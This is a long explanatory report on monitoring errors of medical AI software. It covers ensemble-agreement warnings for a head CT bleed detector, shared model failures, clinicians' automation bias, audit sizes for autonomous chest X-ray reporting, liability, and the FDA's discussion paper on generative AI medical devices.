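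Comparing the accuracy gains with the false-alarm rates is misleading because the percentages have different bases. Each gain is relative to the accuracy of one type of answer, while the false-alarm rates fit the other figures only if they are shares of all scans. For "bleed" answers at 30% prevalence, the 4.7% gain is about five times the 0.89% false-alarm rate, but the monitor would flag about as many correct answers as errors.

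The two outcomes are also not equally important. At 5% prevalence, a radiologist who rechecked all 18 "no bleed" answers with a red warning could find four missed bleeds, which seems well worth the time. The other 16 or so missed bleeds are a larger problem because they would get no red warning. The figures imply that, at every prevalence, about 19% of missed bleeds get a red warning. Slightly more, about 22%, get a green light because all five networks miss them too, and this gives the radiologist extra reassurance in a wrong answer. The rest get a yellow light.

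Carey associates the 30% prevalence with emergency care, but Stanford's own emergency department, at 6.5%, is much closer to the 5% rows.

### Training data and the number of models

The team trained the networks on up to 18,370 scans from a 2019 RSNA competition, then repeated the work with 50%, 25% and 5% of them. More data generally made EMM better at detecting errors. The benefit leveled off after about 10,000 scans according to the preprint, but at roughly 25% of the data, or 4,592 scans, according to the policy brief.

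At 5% prevalence, more training data didn't always help. The best results came from large networks trained on 25% of the scans or small ones trained on 5% (918 scans). Fang and colleagues suggest that large networks trained on all the scans had adapted too closely to the training set, in which 41% of scans showed a bleed. If so, a hospital may not need a large dataset to build a monitor, but it would have to test several versions at its own prevalence.

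Adding networks also improved error detection. By one measure, detection improved from one network to four and was about the same with five. By another, it kept improving up to five.

### Whether the models fail on different cases

EMM depends on its networks being right when the product is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the mathematics for two models. If they are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

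P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose the head CT software and a monitoring model each miss 10% of bleeds. If their errors are unrelated, 1% of bleeds are missed by both, so the monitor catches nine of every ten that the software misses. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% are missed by both, and the monitor catches fewer than half of those the software misses.

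Stanford's results suggest that the errors were strongly related. All five networks missed 22% of the bleeds that the product missed. If each network had missed 40% of those bleeds independently, all five would have missed only about 1%. The silent errors mostly involved extremely subtle bleeds and features that closely resembled blood. Disagreement was also most common on scans with small bleeds, so a small bleed makes a warning more likely, but it can also be so subtle that every network misses it and no warning appears.

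All the models can miss a subtle bleed because they work from the same few altered pixels. The four products in the Seoul study came from different companies, yet each missed between 17% and 35% of small bleeds and no large ones. The study doesn't report whether they missed bleeds in the same patients.

In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026) trained three very different kinds of network on the same 103 patients and tested them on 133 patients from other sources. All three failed on the same patients. They missed small tumors in about two of three cases, and the training scans had contained almost no small tumors. Using different designs can't make up for examples missing from the shared training data.

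EMM's five networks also have much in common. They use two types of design, ResNet and DenseNet. All five started from weights learned on ordinary photographs and were then trained on the same scans with the same labels. The product's maker hasn't disclosed its training data, so the product may have been trained on some of those scans as well.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, estimate how much such overlap costs. They combined pretrained image models into groups of four and tested them on five tasks that involve outlining organs, tumors and other structures. For *M* models whose failures have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent models is

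*M* ÷ [1 + (*M* − 1) × ρ]

By this measure, groups of four models were equivalent to between 1.6 and 2.9 independent models on average, depending on the task. If EMM's five networks had a failure correlation of 0.4, they would be equivalent to about two independent models.

Choosing a monitor that differs more from the product may reduce shared errors less than choosing a more accurate one. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of language models judge whether statements were true. With one method of reading the models' internal signals, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Two models can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong, so a very accurate monitor limits shared errors however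 similar it is to the product.

A hospital with a very accurate monitor should consider using that model instead of the one it monitors. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three FDA-cleared bleed detectors on the same 3,902 scans from a Stockholm hospital. Two found 61% and 64% of the bleeds, and the third, made by Aidoc, found 90%. If radiologists corrected every error that drew a red warning, EMM would raise the Stanford product's sensitivity from 60% to about 67%. The two hospitals' scans may differ in difficulty, but replacing a weak product could raise sensitivity more than monitoring it would.

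The Stockholm study also shows how an evaluation can miss shared errors. Its researchers reviewed the images only if a radiologist or one of the products had reported a possible bleed. The other 3,517 scans counted as negative, so if the radiologists and all the products had missed a bleed, they would all have been scored as correct.

### What the study did not test

No radiologist used EMM in the study. The accuracy gains depend on the assumption that a radiologist always gives the right answer after a red warning, which is least likely to hold for the subtle bleeds the product had trouble with. The study also didn't measure whether green lights make radiologists less careful.

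The thresholds may perform less well on other data, because the team chose them, with advice from radiologists, after seeing how accurate the product was at each level of agreement. The team also describes only one evaluation dataset. A fairer test would fix the thresholds first and then apply them to new scans, preferably from another hospital. Resampling is also limited because it changes how many patients have a bleed but not what the bleeds look like. In an outpatient clinic, bleeds might be smaller as well as rarer.

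Fang and colleagues propose tracking agreement over time to detect performance drift, but didn't test this. A fall in agreement would show that something had changed, but not whether the product or the monitor had become less accurate. They expect the method to work for other diseases, which is also untested. Their policy brief adds that performance differed by gender, age and race, probably because the training data underrepresented some groups or didn't match the test population.

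### Other ways to detect errors

Several recent studies compare signals of error by their area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Gupta and Singla (2026), in *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, used a single "referee" model to check software that outlines polyps in colonoscopy images. They counted an outline as a failure if it overlapped too little with the one drawn by experts. On 1,223 images from outside the training data, a referee of a different design had an AUC of 0.960 for detecting failures, and one of the same design had 0.923. A third referee, MedSAM, had a very different design but a lower AUC (0.863), because it needs a starting box and they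 took that box from the output of the software being checked. A monitor that uses the product's output to produce its own can repeat the product's mistakes.

Many of the failures were easy to detect because the first model had found no polyp in an image that contained one. Excluding images in which either model's outline was empty lowered the AUC to 0.876 when the second model had a different design from the first, and to 0.783 when it had the same design.

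The first model's empty outlines are good evidence on shared errors. In 177 of the 1,223 images, the first model found nothing but the referee of a different design marked something. The referee of the same design also found nothing in 130 of those 177 (73%). Using a different design clearly helped here, even though both referees had learned from the same collection of images as the first model. But Gupta and Singla had already removed 25 images in which both the first model and the referee of a different design found nothing. Those were polyps that both models missed, like a thin bleed that every model overlooks, so the reported AUC leaves out some of the most important failures.

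They also tested a method that needs no second model. It makes slightly altered copies of an image, for example brighter or blurred ones, and checks whether the answer changes. Its AUC was 0.905. A hospital could try this with a closed product, as long as the product accepts altered images.

Results on chest images are more modest. In *CANDOR* (2026), deep ensembles detected errors with an average AUC of 0.759, while two methods that measure how far an image is from familiar ones reached 0.677 and 0.659. Such methods struggle with subtle errors, according to *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025). That paper instead measures how much small alterations to an X-ray change the model's internal representation, which a hospital can't see in a closed product.

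In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), two models that read chest X-rays tended to disagree about subtle or ambiguous findings. The cases that both got wrong typically had several findings at once. The studies' AUCs come from different tasks and definitions of error, so they don't show which method is best. None of the studies tested whether the warnings improved care.

### Who would validate the monitor

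A hospital would need to know how often the monitor catches the product's errors, which is harder to measure than the product's accuracy. Suppose a monitor catches about 19% of missed bleeds, as EMM did, and a hospital wants to confirm this to within five percentage points. It would need about 237 missed bleeds by the usual formula. If the head CT software misses 10% of bleeds and 5% of patients have one, the hospital would have to collect about 47,000 scans. At 1,000 scans a month, this would take almost four years, and longer if the software missed fewer bleeds. Someone would also have to reread scans to find the missed bleeds.

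The results could also be out of date by then. The meaning of each color depends on how accurate the product is at each level of agreement, so an update to the product could make the thresholds wrong. Drift can also affect the monitor, since a new scanner produces images unlike those used to train either the monitor or the product.

In their policy brief, Fang and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider requiring AI vendors to make monitoring possible as a condition of deployment. They suggest that an independent regulator or certifying body oversee the monitoring, because vendors are reluctant to reveal how their products work. For radiology, they name the American College of Radiology, which is developing an accreditation process for AI.

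An outside body makes sense because a maker that builds the monitor for its own product has a commercial reason to keep warnings rare. Accrediting a hospital, however, may show only that it has a monitor and follows a procedure. To show that the monitor works, the college would need error rates from many hospitals, and its Assess-AI registry could supply some of them. But the registry can't detect errors that the radiologist also makes, so someone would still have to reread a sample of the scans marked green.

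### Whether the monitor is itself a device

The policy brief doesn't cover whether EMM would need FDA authorization. Under the statute, that depends on what the software is for, and a company that sold a monitor like EMM could reasonably argue either way.

EMM's networks look for bleeds in a patient's CT images. When the product answers "no bleed" and the display turns red, all five networks have found a bleed. For the radiologist, this is hardly different from an alert by a second bleed detector, and the company would be selling the monitor to influence how radiologists read that patient's scan. The company could still say that the monitor assesses another product and makes no diagnosis, much as quality control software checks a scanner.

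The argument for treating it as a device is stronger. The exclusion for clinical decision support wouldn't help the company, because it doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images. The company would then need to find a suitable predicate for a 510(k) submission or request De Novo classification. It would also need other training data, since the license for the RSNA scans allows only academic and noncommercial use.

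A maker could instead build the monitor into its own product, and the FDA would then review the two together. It is less clear how the FDA would treat a monitor that a hospital builds only for its own patients, because premarket review mainly covers products that companies sell. Hospitals might find that route easier, but radiologists might begin to rely on the monitor before any outside reviewer had checked it.

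## What clinicians do with a warning about a single case

An estimate of risk helps a patient only if it changes a decision for the better, and no radiologist used the Stanford system in its test. A hospital could use such an estimate in three ways, and each requires different things of the estimate and the clinician.

| Use | What must be true of the estimate | What must be true of the clinician |
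|---|---|---|
| Show it beside the AI's answer | It is usually higher for wrong answers than for right ones | Looks harder at risky cases and decides better after a second look |
| Withhold the AI's answer when the risk is high | It picks out the answers that would mislead | Decides at least as well as with no AI at all |
| Send risky cases to a clinician and let the AI handle the rest | Almost none of the cases it rates as safe contain a dangerous error | Reads a harder mix of cases as well as before |

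### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

Researchers divide the errors that automation bias causes into commission errors, in which a clinician accepts the system's wrong answer, and omission errors, in which a clinician overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. The case of the woman with the thin bleed may have involved an omission error.

The largest effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly. The suggestions were invented for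 the experiment, so these percentages can't be applied to a real product, but they show that experience only partly protects readers from wrong suggestions.

Other experiments found much smaller effects. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall. But in about 7% of cases, an expert replaced an accurate estimate with a worse one because the AI was wrong. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

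In a randomized trial in lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate in only 0.6% of observations after seeing the AI's answer. That percentage is out of all observations, including those in which the AI was right and was unlikely to mislead anyone. The mammogram figures include only cases in which the AI's suggestion was wrong, which is one reason they look so much worse.

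Some clinicians instead rely on AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists whose first diagnosis was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer only 10% of the time (139 of 1,384 cases). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time. A red warning would help doctors like these little, because they already usually reject bad advice. A reliable signal that the AI is probably right would help them more.

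### Showing the estimate

Few experiments have tested the effect of showing clinicians how certain an AI's output is. A 2026 scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that separated the results for correct and incorrect advice. Only two studies in the review tested a display of the AI's certainty, and their results were mixed.

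In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 US clinicians, most of them radiologists, classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians read 10 images without AI, 10 with the AI's answer, and 30 with the answer and its probability. The AI was right about 81% of the time. The researchers called a probability below 90% "low confidence" and compared the results with the stage that showed only the answer.

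Low confidence reduced the clinicians' trust in the answer by 0.16 points and their agreement with it by 0.19 points, both on five-point scales, and increased the time they spent on each image by about 50%.

It is unclear whether the clinicians also became more accurate. The paper reports that high-confidence scores reduced accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which was statistically significant and which it attributes to overreliance, and that low-confidence scores reduced accuracy by 8.7 points, which was not significant. These results can hardly both be right, because the first estimate would have to be about 30 times as precise as the second, and the two were about equally precise on every other measure in the study. Two of the numbers were probably swapped. If so, either high-confidence scores reduced accuracy by nearly nine points, or the clinicians did worse on the low-confidence images,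 which may simply have been harder.

Studies that measure trust leave the same gap. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed AI outlines on spinal MRI scans. When shown the AI's uncertainty, they rated their trust in the outlines higher (3.8 versus 3.2 out of 5) and finished sooner (39 versus 45 seconds). This is good for patients if the outlines were accurate, but not if the physicians became quicker to accept wrong ones. Stated trust is also a poor guide to behavior. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

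A displayed risk can change treatment even when the clinician has read the image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on breast images, some with misleading estimates of the patient's risk. When residents categorized a case correctly despite a misleading estimate, they still chose the management it implied 19% of the time. These were estimates of disease, not of AI error, but a wrong "3% chance of a missed bleed" might similarly sway a decision to send a patient home.

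### Alarm fatigue

Each warning takes time to check. Clinicians who have seen many false warnings may also develop alarm fatigue, responding to new ones more slowly or not at all. At 5% prevalence, only about four of the Stanford system's 18 red warnings about "no bleed" answers would correctly flag a bleed the AI missed. If the radiologist starts dismissing half the warnings without looking, the expected number of these bleeds caught through the warnings falls to about two, while the display still records all 18 warnings as received.

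The ultrasound experiment measured the first part of this process, the extra time. It couldn't measure fatigue, because each clinician read only 50 images. A study of fatigue would have to follow radiologists for months and track how often they act on a warning, ideally with some known errors placed among their scans.

One way to reduce interruptions is to show clinicians fewer suggestions. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) argues that an AI adviser should offer a suggestion only when it is sufficiently confident, because clinicians have to verify each one and a confident mistake takes effort to rule out.

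### Withholding the AI's answer

Developers usually test this idea, called selective prediction, by simulation. They combine the AI's accuracy on the cases it answers with clinicians' unaided accuracy on the rest, assuming that a clinician who receives no answer behaves like one who has no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

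The clinicians treated hypothetical patients, based on real cases, who had been hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a combination of them or none, and each disease had its own treatment. Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw the AI's scores for all three diseases. For the other group, the researchers withheld the wrong scores, along with a few correct ones to make the system less than perfect, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you" instead. The table covers only the diagnoses whose scores were withheld from the second group.

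| | No AI | Wrong answers shown | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments omitted | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong answers eliminated nearly all the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Clinicians still omitted 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing score to mean that the patient didn't have the disease, even though all of them had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. Clinicians may also have thought more readily of the diseases that the AI did score.

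The no-AI cases always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference from baseline, but not why undertreatment rose while overtreatment stayed the same. Clinicians who had used decision support software before omitted two percentage points more treatments than at baseline, compared with 13 points for those who hadn't. That suggests training might help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

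In one respect, this test was easier than real use. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so the system withheld every wrong answer, and about 89% of the answers it withheld were wrong. No monitor in use could perform that well. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) reviews research on medical AI models that can decline to answer and reports that they rarely decline when it matters clinically.

Withholding uncertain answers would create a further problem with the head CT software, which already gives no message when it finds no bleed. A radiologist couldn't tell "no bleed found" from "not sure". The software would need a separate message for uncertain cases, such as "not assessed, read as usual", and the experiment gives reason to doubt that every reader would take even that at face value.

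### Letting the AI handle the safe cases

The first two uses leave a clinician in charge of every case. The third saves far more time because clinicians never see the cases that the AI rates as safe.

*The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* tested a commercial AI product on 990 CT scans that had already been read. The product correctly classified 489 as negative, so it could have cut the number of scans needing a human reader by 49%. But it also missed or underrated 29 scans with findings that the project had classed as intermediate or positive, a false-negative rate of 14%.

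The consequences might have been small, because none of the 29 involved a lung cancer treated during the study period and all count as negative under newer European criteria. But 990 participants will include only a modest number of cancers, so missing none is weak evidence about rare errors. The calculation also covers only the scans the AI would have handled. No one measured how well radiologists would read the other half, where findings are more common and harder to judge.

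### Normal chest X-rays in the United Kingdom

*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) examines a proposal to let software issue the report on any film it classifies as normal, with no radiologist reading it. According to the paper, chest X-rays make up about 40% of diagnostic imaging, and UK hospitals have 30% fewer radiologists than they need.

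UK law currently prevents autonomous reporting. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations require every imaging study to have an identified referrer, practitioner and operator, and on Nash and colleagues' reading, a human operator has to sign the report. A product from the company Oxipit already has a European CE mark for autonomous reporting, but that doesn't override the UK rule. The government's current program is more cautious, with £20 million allocated so that all NHS trusts in England use AI as a second check for radiologists on chest X-rays by 2029, according to Good News For The UK's *Government invests £20m to roll out AI for NHS chest X-ray analysis* (2026).

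A report also has to cover what an X-ray means for the patient. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. Software that analyzes only the image can interpret the X-ray correctly and still leave that patient without the CT scan.

To make misses rare, a maker sets the threshold so that the software calls a film normal only when its score is very low. Studies have reported sensitivity above 99% with such thresholds, but with specificity of only 28% to 67%. Suppose 10% of films are abnormal, sensitivity is 99% and specificity is 50%. Of 1,000 films, the software calls 451 normal, one of them wrongly, which removes 45% of the reading work. To reduce the errors to one in 1,000 "normal" reports at the same specificity, it would need a sensitivity of a little over 99.5%.

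*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a less drastic arrangement tried at a polyclinic in Singapore. Primary care doctors can act at once on films that the AI classifies as normal, while radiologists prioritize those it classifies as abnormal. Radiologists still report every film, usually by the next day. Patients get earlier decisions and the clinic keeps its safety check, but the arrangement does not reduce radiologists' workload, as the UK proposal mainly aims to do.

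### How large an audit has to be

Without radiologists' reports, a hospital has nothing to compare the AI's answers with. Nash and colleagues doubt that incident reports would make up for this, because so few people file them. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the films the AI has called normal.

Suppose the hospital wants to detect a miss rate of one in 1,000 such films. The chance that a single film is not a miss is 0.999, so the chance that *n* films contain no miss is 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that figure must be no more than 0.05:

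*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

| Aim, if the true miss rate is 1 in 1,000 | Films to audit |
|---|---:|
| 95% chance of finding at least one miss | 2,995 |
| 99% chance of finding at least one miss | 4,603 |
| 95% chance, if the auditors recognize only 80% of misses | 3,744 |
| Measure the rate to within half its value | About 15,400 |

If careful auditors find no misses in 2,995 films, the hospital can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below one in 1,000. If they find one miss, the true rate could be anywhere from less than one in 100,000 to about one in 540.

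In the earlier example, a hospital that takes 40,000 chest X-rays a year would have about 18,000 AI reports of "normal". If it audited 5% of them, or 900 a year, it would need more than three years to audit 2,995. At a miss rate of one in 1,000, about 60 patients would have received a wrong report by then, and the audit would probably have found about three of them. Twenty hospitals that pooled their audits could finish in two months, although a faulty scanner at one hospital might not show up in the pooled figure.

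The auditors shouldn't know which films they are auditing, or automation bias could affect the audit too. Hospitals could mix the audit films into the ordinary reading list. That would also address another of Nash and colleagues' concerns, that radiologists who see only abnormal films may lose their sense of what normal looks like.

A random audit of 5% of films can show that the software misses too much, but even a perfect audit does less than the reading it replaces, because 19 of every 20 patients with a missed abnormality get no second reading. A case-level risk estimate could help more of these patients by directing extra readings to the films the software is most likely to have misread. The random sample would still be necessary, because it is the only part of the audit that can find errors in cases the estimate rates as safe.

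### Who is responsible after a warning

Suppose the display turns red, and the radiologist looks again, misses a bleed and sends the patient home. The hospital's records now show that someone was warned about the scan, and a lawyer for the patient would bring that up.

There is a reasonable case for holding the radiologist responsible. At that moment nobody else could act on the warning, and the radiologist could examine the scan, check the patient's history or ask a colleague. Doctors already deal with abnormal laboratory results, many of which turn out to mean nothing. If ignoring warnings never had consequences, some people would ignore all of them.

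But a radiologist who receives mostly false warnings can't know which to believe, and can't inspect the models that produced them. Shifting responsibility would also give companies a reason to protect themselves by warning about more cases, which would increase alarm fatigue and make each warning less useful. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* describes the more general danger that clinicians absorb the legal consequences of an AI's recommendation without enough understanding of it or control over it.

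This argument has gained support in the United Kingdom. Medical Protection, which supports doctors in legal disputes, reports that a national commission advising the country's medical device regulator recognized the "liability sink" risk in its September 2026 report and observed that clinicians shouldn't be accountable for risks they can't realistically manage. Medical Protection was disappointed that the commission made no specific recommendation on updating product liability law. The government has accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations and plans to publish a timetable by spring 2027, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). However, Patient Safety Learning also reports that health professionals who gave evidence to the commission stressed that clinical accountability should continue.

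In the United States, courts will largely decide who is liable. Legal experts quoted in Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn* expect the parties to blame one another, and some will have contracts that reallocate liability among them. Michelle Mello of Stanford's law school thinks courts can resolve such disputes, but slowly and with inconsistent early results.

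A clinician's responsibility for ignoring a warning could reasonably depend on whether they could have done something useful with it. If warnings are rare and usually right, and the hospital provides a second reader, a radiologist who ignores one should have to explain why. If most warnings are false and the radiologist can only look at the same image again, more of the responsibility belongs to the company that set the threshold and the hospital that installed the system. To apply this test, hospitals would need to record how often warnings appear and how often they prove correct across many cases.

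Autonomous reporting removes the clinician from this dispute. Instructions for current radiology products typically make the professional user responsible for every resulting decision, which makes little sense when no professional has read the film. Nash and colleagues report that some people would hold the maker responsible and others the hospital trust, and that the United Kingdom has no established framework for deciding between them.

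## Generative AI devices and the case for accepting more uncertainty at approval

A generative AI device produces new content, such as a paragraph of text, and may accept almost any question, whereas the head CT software answers one question about one kind of image. On August 18, 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In it, the agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device before sale if the maker monitored the device more closely afterward.

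The FDA's discussion paper is not binding and contains 26 questions for the public. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The agency also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas. Many companies had expected draft guidance, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and formal policy could still be months or years away.

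### Why methods for one fixed task fit badly

Two invented devices show the difficulty:

- A **report drafter** analyzes a head CT and writes a draft report, which a radiologist corrects and signs.
- An **aftercare assistant** chats with patients whom a hospital has sent home after a head injury. It answers their questions and tells them whether to come back.

To test the head CT software, a maker collects scans with and without bleeds, but no one can collect every message that patients might send to the assistant. Twenty symptoms, each present or absent, make more than a million combinations, even before counting differences in wording or language. In a passage that Digital Health Insights quotes, the FDA concedes that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" and compares the device to a medical student, whom no school tests on every possible case.

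The outputs are also hard to score. Calculating sensitivity requires answers that are either right or wrong, but a draft report might identify a bleed, put it on the wrong side of the head and leave out a skull fracture. Someone has to decide whether that is one error, two errors or a failed report. Two correct reports can also use entirely different words.

A generative model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it gives dangerous advice one time in 20 when a patient asks a particular question. A tester who asks once has a 95% chance of getting a good answer, and one who asks ten times still has a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A tester would have to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of catching the fault, and that covers only one wording of one question.

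Finally, the device may change without any action by its maker. Many generative devices will rely on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company supplies and updates. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the answers also depend on the maker's prompts, its safety filters and the documents the device consults. A test result applies only to the combination of model, prompts, filters and documents that was tested.

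### Two axes of risk

The FDA suggests judging each function of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The least independent functions give information, such as a score for future heart disease, without pointing to any action. More independent functions direct the user toward an action. At the highest levels, the software itself acts, either under a clinician's supervision or alone.

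The examples below come from the FDA's paper, as the consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes them.

| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke |

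The FDA regards directiveness as a matter of degree, and adding "talk to your doctor" to the output doesn't reduce it. A conversation may begin with general information and become more directive, so the agency would consider how it is likely to develop. Functions for patients may carry more risk than those for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognize a bad answer. Software that sends everyone to the emergency department also does harm, so the FDA would count errors toward too much care as well as too little.

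In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a regulatory specialist compares this grid with ISO 14971, the risk management standard, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The two match only partly, because the grid accounts for the device's independence, which affects whether anyone will catch an error, but not for how often the device makes one. An accurate assistant and an error-prone one would have the same position on the grid if they did the same job. The grid can therefore help to decide how much evidence a device needs, but it doesn't measure the device's risk, let alone the risk to an individual patient.

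The report drafter gives information to a specialist who can check it against the scan, so it belongs toward the less independent end, although a missed bleed could be fatal. The aftercare assistant directs patients to act or stay home, and they can't check its advice. Its errors could be as severe as the drafter's, but it has much more influence over what happens next.

These placements are debatable. An emergency physician may send a patient home because of the words "no bleed seen," even though they aren't a recommendation. In its October comment to the FDA, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asks for objective criteria and worked examples because makers may otherwise describe similar devices differently. Covington notes that the FDA also hasn't explained which functions count as devices, how the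 grid relates to classes I to III, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

### Testing competence before sale

The FDA is considering an approach to evidence modeled loosely on how doctors qualify. A medical board tests a sample of a doctor's knowledge, and the doctor then practices under supervision. A generative device would first go through **benchmarking** (standardized tests outside patient care) and then **clinical confirmation** under more realistic conditions. The maker would test the finished product, with its prompts and filters, because a foundation model's scores don't show how a device that uses it will behave.

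Innolitics lists ten elements of benchmarking in four groups. The tests in the last column are illustrations.

| Group | What the maker would test | Possible test of the aftercare assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies, staying within its role, admitting uncertainty | A patient mentions repeated vomiting in the middle of a question about bandages |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | The assistant should ask about blood thinners before giving advice |
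| Generalizability | Consistent results across repeated runs, wordings and groups of patients | The same symptoms, described in another dialect |
| Agentic ability, where relevant | Planning, noticing tool errors, stopping for human approval | A booking system fails while the assistant is arranging a scan |

The FDA acknowledges that a foundation model may have been trained on the questions and answers in a public benchmark, in which case a high score reflects memorization rather than ability. The agency asks whether independent organizations could keep test sets secret and run some of the tests, according to the law firm WSGR.

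Clinical confirmation could take five forms, in rising order of rigor:

1. The maker runs the device on inputs from past patients.
2. In a shadow deployment, the device runs during real care, but no one treating the patient sees its output.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the device's outputs in real cases.
5. A prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial, follows patients whose care involves the device.

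Shadow deployment suits the report drafter because the maker could compare thousands of drafts with reports that radiologists wrote without seeing them, at no risk to patients. However, it can't show whether radiologists would accept a wrong draft. WSGR reports that the FDA may evaluate the clinician and the AI together, which would address this problem if the maker also measured radiologists working without drafts. Shadow deployment is a poor fit for the aftercare assistant, because a patient's second message depends on the reply to the first, which the patient wouldn't see. The assistant's maker would need to test it with actors and then with real patients.

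The choice of comparator could decide whether a device passes. The FDA mentions a panel of clinicians, a typical clinician in practice, and the care patients would probably get without the device, which might be none. Suppose the assistant misjudges 10% of emergencies, a panel with time to confer misjudges 2%, a typical nurse on a telephone line misjudges 12%, and patients deciding for themselves misjudge 30%. The assistant fails against the panel but passes against the other two. Comparing it with no care is fair only if its users would otherwise have had no one to call. The comparison would be misleading if a hospital had closed its telephone line after buying the assistant, because those patients could have called a nurse before.

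Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are mostly new names for testing that makers already do, and that the FDA skipped the earlier problem of specifying what a device with such varied outputs is supposed to do. Without that specification, a maker has no basis for setting a pass mark. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it implies a general, humanlike ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks.

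The Chamber has a point. A board examination works partly because a doctor who can answer hard questions about head injuries almost certainly knows that repeated vomiting is a warning sign. Nobody has shown that a model's abilities are correlated in the same way, so a high score is weaker evidence about abilities the test didn't cover. The FDA's ten elements are specific enough to become task-based tests, whatever the agency calls them.

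### Monitoring and changes by the model supplier

The FDA describes three ways to monitor a generative device after sale. According to MedTech Dive, the agency would make manufacturers responsible for this monitoring, although clinicians, hospitals and others might help.

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the benchmark on a schedule or after a change | An update that made answers worse on the test cases | New kinds of question from real patients |
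| Review of sampled outputs by independent clinicians | Bad answers that the device gave in practice | Rare errors outside the sample |
| Drift monitoring | A change in the patients, the data or the model's components | Whether the answers became worse |

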